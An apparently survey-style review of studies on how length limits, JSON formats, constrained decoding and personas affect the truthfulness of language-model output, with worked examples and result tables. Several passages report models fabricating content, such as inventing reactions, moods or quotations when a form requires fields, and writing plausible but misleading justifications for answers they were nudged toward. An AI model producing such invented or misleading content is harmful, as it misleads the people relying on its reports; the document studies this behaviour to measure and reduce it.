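Length limits don't seem to explain the changes of tense either, because "is" saves no space compared with "was". Human summaries are further evidence that a summary can be short without overgeneralising. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of new research, written by experts for doctors. Its summaries of the 100 full articles were not significantly more likely to be generalised than the articles themselves. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more likely to be generalised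 than the articles, and their odds of being generalised were almost five times those of the human summaries. (If 20% of human summaries were generalised, five times the odds would mean about 55%, not 100%.) The journal's writers were experts addressing experts, so a press office might do no better than the models.

These results also give some reason to doubt the prediction that strict length limits would remove hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the overgeneralised claims often contained words such as "suggests" or "may". One abstract reported that patients who took aspirin after hip or knee replacements had more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective". It kept a hedge but omitted the 90-day period and the fact that all the patients had osteoarthritis. At least in these summaries, the models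 seem more likely to omit who was studied and for how long than to omit hedges.

### Whether it helps to ask for accuracy

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised summary (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3 times). DeepSeek's share of generalised summaries rose from 46% to 87%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't help it, but they stress that this is untested. Summary length may be a simpler explanation. A summary counts as generalised if it contains even one broad conclusion, so a prompt that leads a model to write more gives it more chances to fail. If each sentence had a 20% chance of being too broad, 49% of three-sentence summaries would fail and 74% of six-sentence ones. The statistical analysis did not include length as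 a variable, so the effect may partly reflect longer summaries rather than less careful ones.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, did help. The odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense. They didn't test this, but it has an advantage over a general plea for accuracy because it specifies exactly what to preserve. A user could similarly ask the model to state who took part, for how long and what the treatment was compared with.

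Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. The objection has some force. One abstract in the study reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. A summary that says coffee "does not significantly increase" them counts as an overgeneralisation, though few readers would feel misled. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes warranted. They compared each summary with the original text and did not judge whether the wider claims were true. Their percentages therefore measure departures from the source, some of them harmless. The claim about dulaglutide is more serious because a doctor might act on it.

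### Plain-language summaries

Medical summaries for patients must meet a length limit and use plain language, which makes generic claims tempting. "Dulaglutide helps young people with diabetes" is easy to read, and patients mostly want to know what a result means for them rather than what happened to a sample.

But readers may want less simplification than models offer. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics. The models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, higher than either group of people did. When asked to say in their own words how science should be reported, people clearly disfavoured generics, while ChatGPT-5 preferred them. The paper suggests that models may overuse generics in summaries because they overestimate how credible generics are. If so, a model's plain style may broaden claims even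 without a length limit.

A short summary can still be hard to read. *Not too long do read* (2025) tested models on extremely short summaries of scientific papers. The summaries varied widely in length, and they could be harder to read than the abstracts, probably partly because a writer who has to fit a study into a sentence keeps the technical terms and cuts the words that explain them. A patient might then get a text that is less complete and less clear.

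The 17-word version of the dulaglutide result is fairly plain and still states the limits of the trial. A patient may not know what a placebo is, but replacing the word with "a dummy drug" would add only two words. This result is simple enough to state plainly without misstating its scope. That is harder when the limits are technical, such as when a result holds only for patients with a certain mutation.

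### Apple's news notifications

The best-known errors in very short summaries came from Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on iPhones. One feature combined several notifications from the same app into a single line. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reports that one of these lines, in December 2024, included "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering a health insurer's chief executive, had not shot himself. The other two items in the line, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

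A similar notification from the *New York Times* app in November reportedly included "Netanyahu arrested", although the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that other alerts under the BBC's name said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

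In January 2025 Apple suspended notification summaries for news apps and said it was working on improvements (BBC News, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). It restored them that July in a test version of iOS 26, with the summaries labeled and in italics (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). The settings now included a warning that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines" (AppleInsider, *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*).

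Nobody isolated brevity as the cause of these errors. 9to5Mac pointed out that the feature appeared to have merged three separate headlines into the line about Mangione. Headlines are already compressed, so the model may have had little context. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, believed that a small model of about 3 billion parameters wrote the summaries on the phone. A larger model might have written equally short lines without these mistakes. The number of accurate notifications isn't public, so these cases can't show how common the errors were.

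They do show that a small cut can make a summary false. "Netanyahu arrested" is only one word shorter than "Netanyahu arrest warrant". Readers also saw these lines under the name of a news organisation they trusted, with no sign of doubt, and often had no reason to open the story.

### Harmless and misleading omissions

One test of whether a summary misleads is whether readers would take back a conclusion they drew from it if they learned what it left out. This is a better test than counting omissions, because every summary leaves something out. The table applies it to some earlier examples.

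| Short version | What it leaves out | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The council closed Mill Bridge on Tuesday. | the inspectors | nothing |
| Take up to four tablets a day. | the warning for people with kidney disease | that the dose is safe for everyone |
| Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control. | the comparison with a placebo | that it works better than other drugs |
| Netanyahu arrested | the warrant | that he is in custody |

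The headline about Netanyahu is false, so any fact-checker would catch it. The statements about tablets and dulaglutide are harder to catch because they agree with their sources and mislead only by omission. Both statements get perfect scores for factual precision, and factual recall gives the kidney warning no more weight than the inspectors.

Whether an omission misleads also depends on the reader. A doctor who wants to prescribe dulaglutide needs the exact doses from the trial, but a patient doesn't. The kidney warning matters only to some patients, and they may not know they need it. A summary for an unknown audience should therefore keep such a warning even if most readers don't need it.

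Where information appears in a source can affect whether a model's summary includes it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared models' summaries of product reviews and news content with the beginning, middle and end of each source. On average, the summaries were slightly closer to the beginning, with average similarity of 0.83 to 0.86, against 0.82 to 0.84 for the other parts. By the paper's stricter measure, only 4% to 8% of cases showed a clear preference for the beginning over the middle. Favouring the beginning does little harm in a news story, which usually opens with the main facts. It could matter more in a scientific paper, where the limitations often come near the end, or in a leaflet that puts the warnings after the dose.

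A tight length limit can force a writer to leave something out, but the omission doesn't have to mislead. If there is no room for both a claim and the condition it depends on, the writer can omit both. For example, if a leaflet's summary has no room for both the dose and the kidney warning, it could leave them out and say "Read the leaflet before taking these tablets". This tells the patient less than "Take up to four tablets a day", but it won't lead anyone with kidney disease to take the tablets without seeing a doctor.

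## Output formats and forced answers

Developers who build language models into software usually need output that another program can read, so they often ask for JSON. A reply about Mill Bridge might then be `{"status": "closed", "day": "Tuesday"}`.

Formats like JSON offer the cleanest test of whether formal demands make a model less truthful, because a JSON text field can hold any sentence, whereas rhyme rules out most wordings of a fact. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax* that moving from prose to JSON should change only the presentation. If accuracy falls anyway, the cause must lie in how the model or the software produces the text, since the true wordings are still available. The exception is a field that accepts only certain values, because the list may not include the true one.

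### Masking and exact sampling

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. At each step of constrained decoding, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This process, called masking, ensures that a valid ending exists but doesn't account for how likely the model is to write one.

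Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Without constraints, the model would complete A with a valid ending 1% of the time and B every time. A valid text that starts with A therefore has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one that starts with B has a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Exact sampling keeps these proportions among the valid texts, so it picks A in 0.009 / 0.109 of cases, or about 8%. Masking allows both first tokens because each can lead to a valid text, so it still picks A 90% of the time and then forces an ending that the model would rarely have chosen.

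| Method | Valid text starting with A | Valid text starting with B | Invalid text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.9% | 10% | 89.1% |
| Exact sampling | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |

For example, a form might ask whether Mill Bridge will stay closed for six months and accept only "Yes" or "Unclear". If the model would usually write "Yes, if the repairs go to plan", masking keeps the "Yes" and cuts off the condition. Exact sampling would mostly give "Unclear", which is closer to the news item's "may". But exact sampling isn't always more truthful, because it only preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid answers, and those can favor a false one.

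*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with 17 equally likely valid strings, only one of which starts with 0. Masking produces that string half the time instead of one time in 17. Exact sampling is rarely practical, because the software would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations at every step. It could instead generate complete drafts until one is valid, but even in the A and B example it would discard 89% of them. Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to estimate each token's chance of leading to a valid text. Its results were four to five times closer to exact sampling than masking's, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and it took at most 25% longer.

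### The first dispute

The claim that formats harm accuracy became prominent with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models. On reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally meant lower accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of school maths problems in prose, but 49% when it had to follow a JSON schema, which specifies the fields an answer must contain. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, enforced JSON sometimes helped, perhaps because it prevented answers outside the list.

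In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the constrained decoding tool Outlines, published *Say What You Mean*, Kurt's reply to Tam and colleagues. Kurt objected that the prose and JSON prompts were different. One JSON prompt told the model to use a tool but didn't name the tool, list the fields or mention JSON. Tam and colleagues had also used a second model to extract the answers. When Kurt tried three extraction methods on one set of their recorded outputs, the scores ranged from 35% to 61%.

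Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with new prompts. Constrained decoding came out slightly ahead on all three:

- 78% against 77% on school maths
- 77% against 73% on joining the last letters of four names
- 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects

The gains are small, and they were reported for one model by a company that sells the technique. On the last-letter task, both scores came from a prompt that asked for JSON. That comparison suggests masking did no harm, but it doesn't test whether asking for JSON lowered the scores.

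### Separating the request from the masking

Lee and colleagues measured the two harmful effects separately. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones, available only through their makers' services. The models answered competition maths problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles in prose and in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Each format had a place for reasoning, then one for the answer. A correct answer counted even if the model broke the format.

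For the open models, this gave 144 comparisons with prose, half of them with masking. The difference was statistically significant in 76 comparisons, and 72 of those were losses. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Losses were most common in maths and rare in science, though the science test was the smallest and so the least able to detect them.

The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Masking raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 56% to 92% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt left most of the loss in place.

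One possible reason is that the models wrote out less of their working. In 71% of cases, the formatted answer was shorter than the prose one. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the length changed a lot in either direction. That link is a correlation, and some answers would have changed anyway, because the researchers sampled one answer per question at a setting that makes output fairly random.

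Two remedies worked well on the reasoning tasks. Two-pass generation (prose first, then the format) significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Hidden reasoning before the visible answer helped in 43 and hurt in 11. On the science questions, the two-pass answers often beat the original prose by several points, so the second pass may do more than reformat. That helps on an exam but is a risk when the second pass is supposed to preserve the content of the first.

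Asking for LaTeX also made open-ended writing worse, lowering a judge model's scores by 5 to 16 points. The scores barely changed when the researchers removed the markup, so the LaTeX code alone did not explain the drop. Two-pass generation recovered part of this loss, but hidden reasoning did not.

Three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) gained one to three points on average from the request. The older GPT-5-nano lost about five. Masking caused one large failure, a 59-point drop in GPT-5.4-nano's maths accuracy in XML. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problems. It had no such trouble with JSON, so its training may have covered JSON better than other formats.

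### Large schemas and unfinished reasoning

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that formats do harm when the model has to fill them in before it has finished reasoning, and when the task already stretches its abilities. Fan gave four closed models 100 hard maths problems and a 1,774-character JSON prompt. The models had to restate the problem, classify it, list pitfalls, verify each step and suggest another method, all before giving the final answer.

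| Model | Short prose prompt | Prose with the same sections | Large JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 44.0% |

(A dash marks a missing result.)

The middle column shows that the extra sections explain only part of the loss. In a related experiment, a small JSON schema with one reasoning field and one answer field caused almost no loss for these models, so JSON itself isn't the problem for them.

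Much of Haiku's loss came from a 2,048-token limit on answers, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. With four times the limit, its accuracy rose to 84%. A developer could easily mistake this truncation for bad reasoning. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly helped that model.

When the models reasoned freely first and then wrote JSON in the same response, Haiku recovered 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. Both also stayed within about a point of their prose scores when they reasoned in one turn and submitted the answer in another.

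Fan also questions whether the strongest models are immune. On 133 competition problems, JSON lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 96.2% to 91.0%. That seven-problem difference could be due to chance. Sonnet had seemed immune, but this is uncertain too, because it scored only 60% and 63% in a later rerun with the large schema. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, but Sonnet's results under the other conditions stayed stable.

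### When masking helps

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt and the expected format the same and only switched masking on or off. Across the open models they tested, accuracy was at least as high with masking as without it.

They also offer a proof that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the reasoning is fixed and the format allows that answer. In the example with A and B, masking raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.9% to 90% if that answer starts with A. If it starts with B, its probability stays at 10%, which is no worse than with no constraint, but exact sampling would have raised it to 92%. The proof doesn't cover this comparison with exact sampling, or masking that alters the reasoning itself.

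Much of the measured gain came from making answers readable to the scoring program, because Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer in the wrong format as wrong. Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% with masking, but the program could read only 0.2% of the model's answers without masking. Nguyen and colleagues also rejected valid JSON if the model had wrapped it in the markers that chatbots put around code. A user reading such a reply would not see it as false.

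Other gains came from correcting wrong answers. On the last-letter task, one model correctly identified the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". When the format required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". That requirement raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 17 points. But it also changed correct answers with spaces, such as "h e n e", to "hene", so gains like this don't all come from correcting wrong answers.

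| Study | What it compares | Answer in the wrong format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | prose, a request for a format, and the same request with masking | counts if correct | the request costs open models more than masking does |
| Fan | prose, small schemas and large schemas, without masking | counts if correct | large schemas hurt weaker models on hard problems |
| Nguyen and colleagues | the same prompt with and without masking | counts as wrong | masking helps or makes no difference |

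All three studies support letting the model reason in free text and format the answer afterwards. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, with masking on throughout, Llama 3 8B solved 2% of the last-letter problems when it had to reason inside JSON, but 71% when it reasoned freely and put only the answer in JSON. Kurt had earlier got 77% from the same model on this task with reasoning inside JSON, using a prompt that included a worked example. The gap between 2% and 77% suggests that the prompt can matter more than the format.

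The studies disagree about masking mainly because they score badly formatted answers differently. They also disagree about whether a simple request for JSON does harm. Lee and colleagues found losses with simple schemas, mostly in open models, whereas Fan tested only closed models. Open models may therefore have trouble even with small schemas, and many closed models only with large ones.

However, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three open models. Asking for JSON barely lowered accuracy, but masking lowered it by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The test used 200 school maths problems, which are easier than most of Lee and colleagues' tasks, so the models may have had less written reasoning to lose. The effect of masking also varied too much between models for an average to be reliable.

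### Answering before reasoning

A format can do more harm if it puts the answer before the reasoning, because the model then has to solve the problem without that reasoning. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer first in all its JSON-mode replies on the last-letter task, so some of the loss they attributed to JSON came from answering before reasoning.

Formats that leave no room for written reasoning can have the same effect. When Fan asked for JSON with only an answer field, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hard maths problems fell from 56% to 17%. The other three models lost little or no accuracy, perhaps because they wrote out some reasoning despite the instruction. In another test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call (a structured message to another program) and usually wrote no reasoning first.

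Accuracy seems to depend more on the order in which a model writes its reasoning and answer than on their order on the page. Diffusion language models can fill in different parts of a text in any order, so they may settle the answer before they finish the reasoning printed above it. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), delaying the answer improved accuracy in all three diffusion models tested.

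Models can answer some questions without written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) removed models' reasoning before they gave a final answer. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers, so in those cases the answer was mostly fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. An answer-first format should therefore do little harm to accuracy on questions a model can answer from memory, and more on problems it has to work through.

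This evidence supports the prediction, drawn from Levý's account of translation, that a fixed format can make a model commit too early. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to let the model reason in free text first. *Prove What You Can* (2026) tested five recent models on logical inference, using a JSON format in which each part began with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of that with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one set of problems and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

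When a model commits to an answer early, that may also affect the reasons it gives afterward. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models were nudged toward a wrong answer and then wrote plausible but misleading justifications for it.

### Required fields and missing evidence

The accuracy studies measure wrong answers, which are only part of untruthfulness. Nearly all their questions have a correct answer, and their scores don't show whether a model dropped a hedge, left out a warning or invented a fact. A form can cause a different kind of error when it requires information the model doesn't have.

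In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested this with invented social media posts. Each post came with a count of likes and replies but not the replies themselves. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty field, and in JSON that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a quotation. Any specific description of the reaction counted as fabrication.

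| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a form causing false statements. It almost never described the missing replies when answering in prose, but always did when the fields were required. Haiku refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose, and Opus usually refused too. These refusals avoided false statements but broke the required format, which counts against the idea that models always sacrifice content before form. However, a program that expects JSON may crash when it receives a refusal.

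The form can't explain much for most of the open models or for Sonnet, because they already invented reactions in prose. The study has a single author, Usman, and it used artificial posts and a model to judge the prose answers. But the change in GPT-5.5 was so large that chance or a few misjudged answers are unlikely to explain it.

A second test shows that a list of options without "unknown" is riskier than a text field, where a model can write that the information is missing. The test used support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from such a list and did so in all 20 trials, for example with "frustrated". When the form asked for a quotation, it never invented one and wrote that none was available.

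Adding such an option solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but not for the open models, even when masking guaranteed that they could choose it. Five of the open models never chose it for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation in 40 trials each. Telling a model not to infer sentiment didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.5 still filled in the required fields every time.

A plain request for JSON can also change the content of an answer when no answer is wrong, although this misleads nobody. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave less varied answers in JSON than in ordinary chat. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in chat and 64% in JSON.

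A program that checks only the format of an answer won't catch false content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. The benchmark has no prose version for comparison, so these errors may have nothing to do with the format. If a form requires a reopening date for Mill Bridge and the council hasn't announced one, any correctly written date will still pass the format check. A field that also accepts "not announced" would at least allow a true answer.

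## Personas and imitated styles

A persona prompt specifies who should speak but leaves the form of the answer open. "Answer as a medieval physician" may be a request for archaic English, for an answer limited to what a physician knew in 1300, or for the theories he believed. Whether a false answer counts as distortion depends on which of these the user wanted.

### Voice, knowledge and belief

Suppose a user asks such a physician what causes malaria. These replies are illustrations, not outputs from a model.

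| What the user wants | Reply | True today? | Plausible in 1300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voice only | "'Tis the bite of a gnat, good sir, that putteth in the blood a creature too small to see." | Yes | No |
| The voice and the knowledge | "It cometh most to those who dwell by marshes." | Yes | Yes |
| The voice, the knowledge and the beliefs | "Foul air riseth from the marsh and corrupteth the humours." | No | Yes |

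The physician's reply that foul air causes malaria is false, but a novelist would want it from the character. It is a performative assertion, because the novelist knows that the physician is a role. A traveller who chose the voice for fun and wants to avoid malaria might believe the reply and leave his mosquito net at home. A reply that blamed gnats would help him more, though a historian would object to the anachronism.

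A model writing in an old voice can make false statements that people of the period would not have believed. If the physician said that malaria strikes only left-handed people, he would be wrong by modern standards and also out of character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, therefore sort statements by whether they are true today and whether the persona would have accepted them. *Chronologic* (2026) similarly handles requests such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s" by checking separately whether an answer is accurate, fits the writer's social perspective and matches the style of the period.

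### Whether the model's own knowledge changes

A model playing a historical figure may blame foul air for disease while still representing the claim internally as false. To test this, Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical personas, using prompts and several kinds of training. They measured the effect with a probe, a simple classifier that learns from a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

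Prompting changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's scores. Even fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of false period beliefs by only 0.05. Such probes may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether it is true, so the researchers also tested behaviour. They had the model assert a period belief, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models defended 14% of the false period beliefs, compared with 65% of statements that were true both then and now. The models often backed down while staying in character.

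A more intensive form of character training had a larger effect. Models trained that way defended 62% of the false period beliefs and were also more likely to deny modern facts. A model given a persona only through a prompt, however, seems to express false period beliefs as part of the role, without losing the correct knowledge. The user could probably get the correct answer by asking the model to step out of character, but has to realise that there is a reason to ask.

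### Characters who know too much

Models that imitate a character's voice are often bad at imitating the character's ignorance. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters. They asked the models, in character, whether they knew of something outside the character's time or world, then separately asked a factual question about that thing, with "I cannot answer that question" or similar as one of five options.

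In 91% of cases, GPT-4o correctly said that the character lacked the knowledge, but it declined to answer the factual question in only 19%. The figures were 87% and 45% for GPT-5.5, and 94% and 64% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models could usually work out what the character didn't know, but often answered anyway. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate this, because four of the five options are answers to the question.

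In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) let the characters speak freely. In one scene, two mechanics talk about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, but they speak Spanish, which the character listening nearby doesn't know. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. The score is the share of replies that mention their own scene's secret minus the share that mention the twin's, so lucky guesses cancel out.

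Across 11 open models, the score was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of the models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive. Five of six proprietary models seldom revealed the secret, and GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character spoke, but 3 points when the model was allowed more reasoning.

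Even good results could depend on details of the input. Gemma-4-31B rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. The reliable fix was to give the model only what the character could observe.

Most of these leaks are failures of role-play but not of truthfulness. *Staying In Character* (2026), a benchmark built from eight novels, marks a correct answer as a failure if the character couldn't know it at that point in the story. For someone who wants facts in an imitated voice, the same leak is harmless or even useful. It also counts against the prediction that a model imitating a speaker will adopt the speaker's beliefs, since the model often keeps its modern knowledge.

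However, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Concept Incongruence* that models playing historical figures kept answering questions about events after the figures' deaths, and were less accurate than when they answered without a role. They traced the loss of accuracy to a shift in how the models represented time, so a role can make a model less accurate even on facts it was not asked to forget.

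*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting leading models of the time produced a convincing period voice either. According to the paper, the only sure way to avoid anachronism was to train a model solely on books from the period, which made the writing less fluent.

### Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

Many users begin a request with a line such as "You are an expert in biology", hoping for a better answer. Two large studies have conflicting results on whether this works.

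Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that it does harm on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In their main comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a persona of about five tokens and to 66.3% with one of about 150. (The paper also presents PRISM, a training method that applies a persona's style only to requests where it helps.) The losses differed greatly between models:

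| Model | No persona | Expert matched to the subject | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The large drop for Llama-3.1-8B is probably weak evidence of what the model knew. On social science questions its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The persona for those questions was a generic helpful assistant, and with the same persona the model still got 68.0% on a category of miscellaneous subjects. The scoring method is a likely explanation. A program compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D instead of having it write an answer, so a prompt that made one letter more likely could sharply lower the score without affecting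 the model's knowledge. The persona also replaced Llama's default instructions, and removing those alone lowered the score by 4.4 points.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall, but they didn't test this directly. When models wrote answers with a persona, a judge model's scores fell in coding, maths and humanities but rose in the other five categories, though each category had only ten questions. In one case, Mistral-7B without a persona correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With the persona of a mathematician devoted to accuracy, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one.

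*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. However, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse in 22% of tasks when the persona was a narrow specialist.

| | Hu and colleagues | Luz de Araujo and colleagues |
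|---|---|---|
| Models | six, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters | nine, with 2 to 72 billion parameters |
| Questions | multiple-choice knowledge questions | 27 tasks in knowledge, logic and maths |
| Expert prompt | about 5 to 150 tokens | one line |
| How they read the answer | from the probabilities of the letters | from the text the model wrote |

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Longer prompts lowered scores more, but even the five-token personas lowered them by 3.6 points. Some of the "no difference" results could be small losses, because in a task with 800 questions and accuracy near 70%, a difference of less than about 4.5 points would usually not be significant if the two sets of answers varied independently. But there can't have been a general loss of that size, since the average effect of expert personas across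 all tasks was slightly positive.

That leaves the scoring method as the most likely reason for the conflict. A model can work towards its answer when it writes one out, but not when the answer is scored by comparing letter probabilities. Nobody appears to have tested this by scoring the same questions and personas both ways.

### Names and favourite colours

More surprisingly, *Principled Personas* found that models can become less accurate when told irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". In the worst case, accuracy on the same tasks fell by almost 30 points.

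That figure is the most extreme of many comparisons. For each task, the researchers took the worst result from twelve names or six colours, which makes a drop more likely than it would be for any single name or colour. But irrelevant details also lowered accuracy significantly on average, so selecting the worst case doesn't explain the whole effect. Larger models were no more resistant to these details than small ones.

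The researchers also tried having the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. Along with explicit instructions to ignore irrelevant details, this made the two largest models more robust but generally made the smaller ones worse.

A model can also become less accurate because it is following the prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues expected models to do worse with an "uneducated" persona than with a graduate one, and counted that result as correct role-play. The largest Llama and Gemma models showed this pattern in more than half of the tasks. On a benchmark that counts only right answers, the same behaviour would look like a loss of ability.

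### Experts who write more

Exam questions give models little room to make things up, but most people use expert personas for open-ended work. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave requests from real chat logs to eight models, with and without the role the user had assigned. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

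Six of the eight models scored 8 to 20 points higher for depth of expert content when given a role, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. When one request about predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries included the words "as a data scientist", a model added that aggressive fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. Without those words, it described a generic prediction method.

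The roles also slightly increased the number of unsupported details, such as statistics and citations with no source in the conversation. Six of the eight models got worse, but none by more than 2.5 points. The effect disappeared when Ji and colleagues took response length into account. An expert role seems to make a model write more, and longer responses contain more details that might be invented. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate as they went beyond the best-known facts. Ji and colleagues didn't check these details against outside sources, so some may be true.

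Giving the models a role had a much larger effect on how well they met formal demands. The researchers had added checkable rules to the requests, such as a ban on commas or a requirement of exactly eight sentences. With a role, the share of answers that followed every rule fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models, and length didn't explain the fall. When a persona and a form conflict, models often keep the persona and break the form, which is another exception to the premise that a model will keep the form and sacrifice the content.

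### Steering a model toward Shakespeare

In the persona studies, style and truth may conflict because of how a model interprets an instruction. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose a more mechanical cause in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*. They steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat toward Shakespearean English and asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A judge model rated only 14% to 35% of the answers truthful when they used five existing steering methods, and 42% when they used their own method, StyliTruth.

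They trace the low scores to attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from one token to another. For each head, they calculated the average difference in activation between Shakespearean and ordinary answers, which gives a style direction *s*. The average difference between truthful and untruthful answers gives a truth direction *t*. Their measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two:

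cos(*s*, *t*) = (*s* · *t*) / (|*s*| |*t*|)

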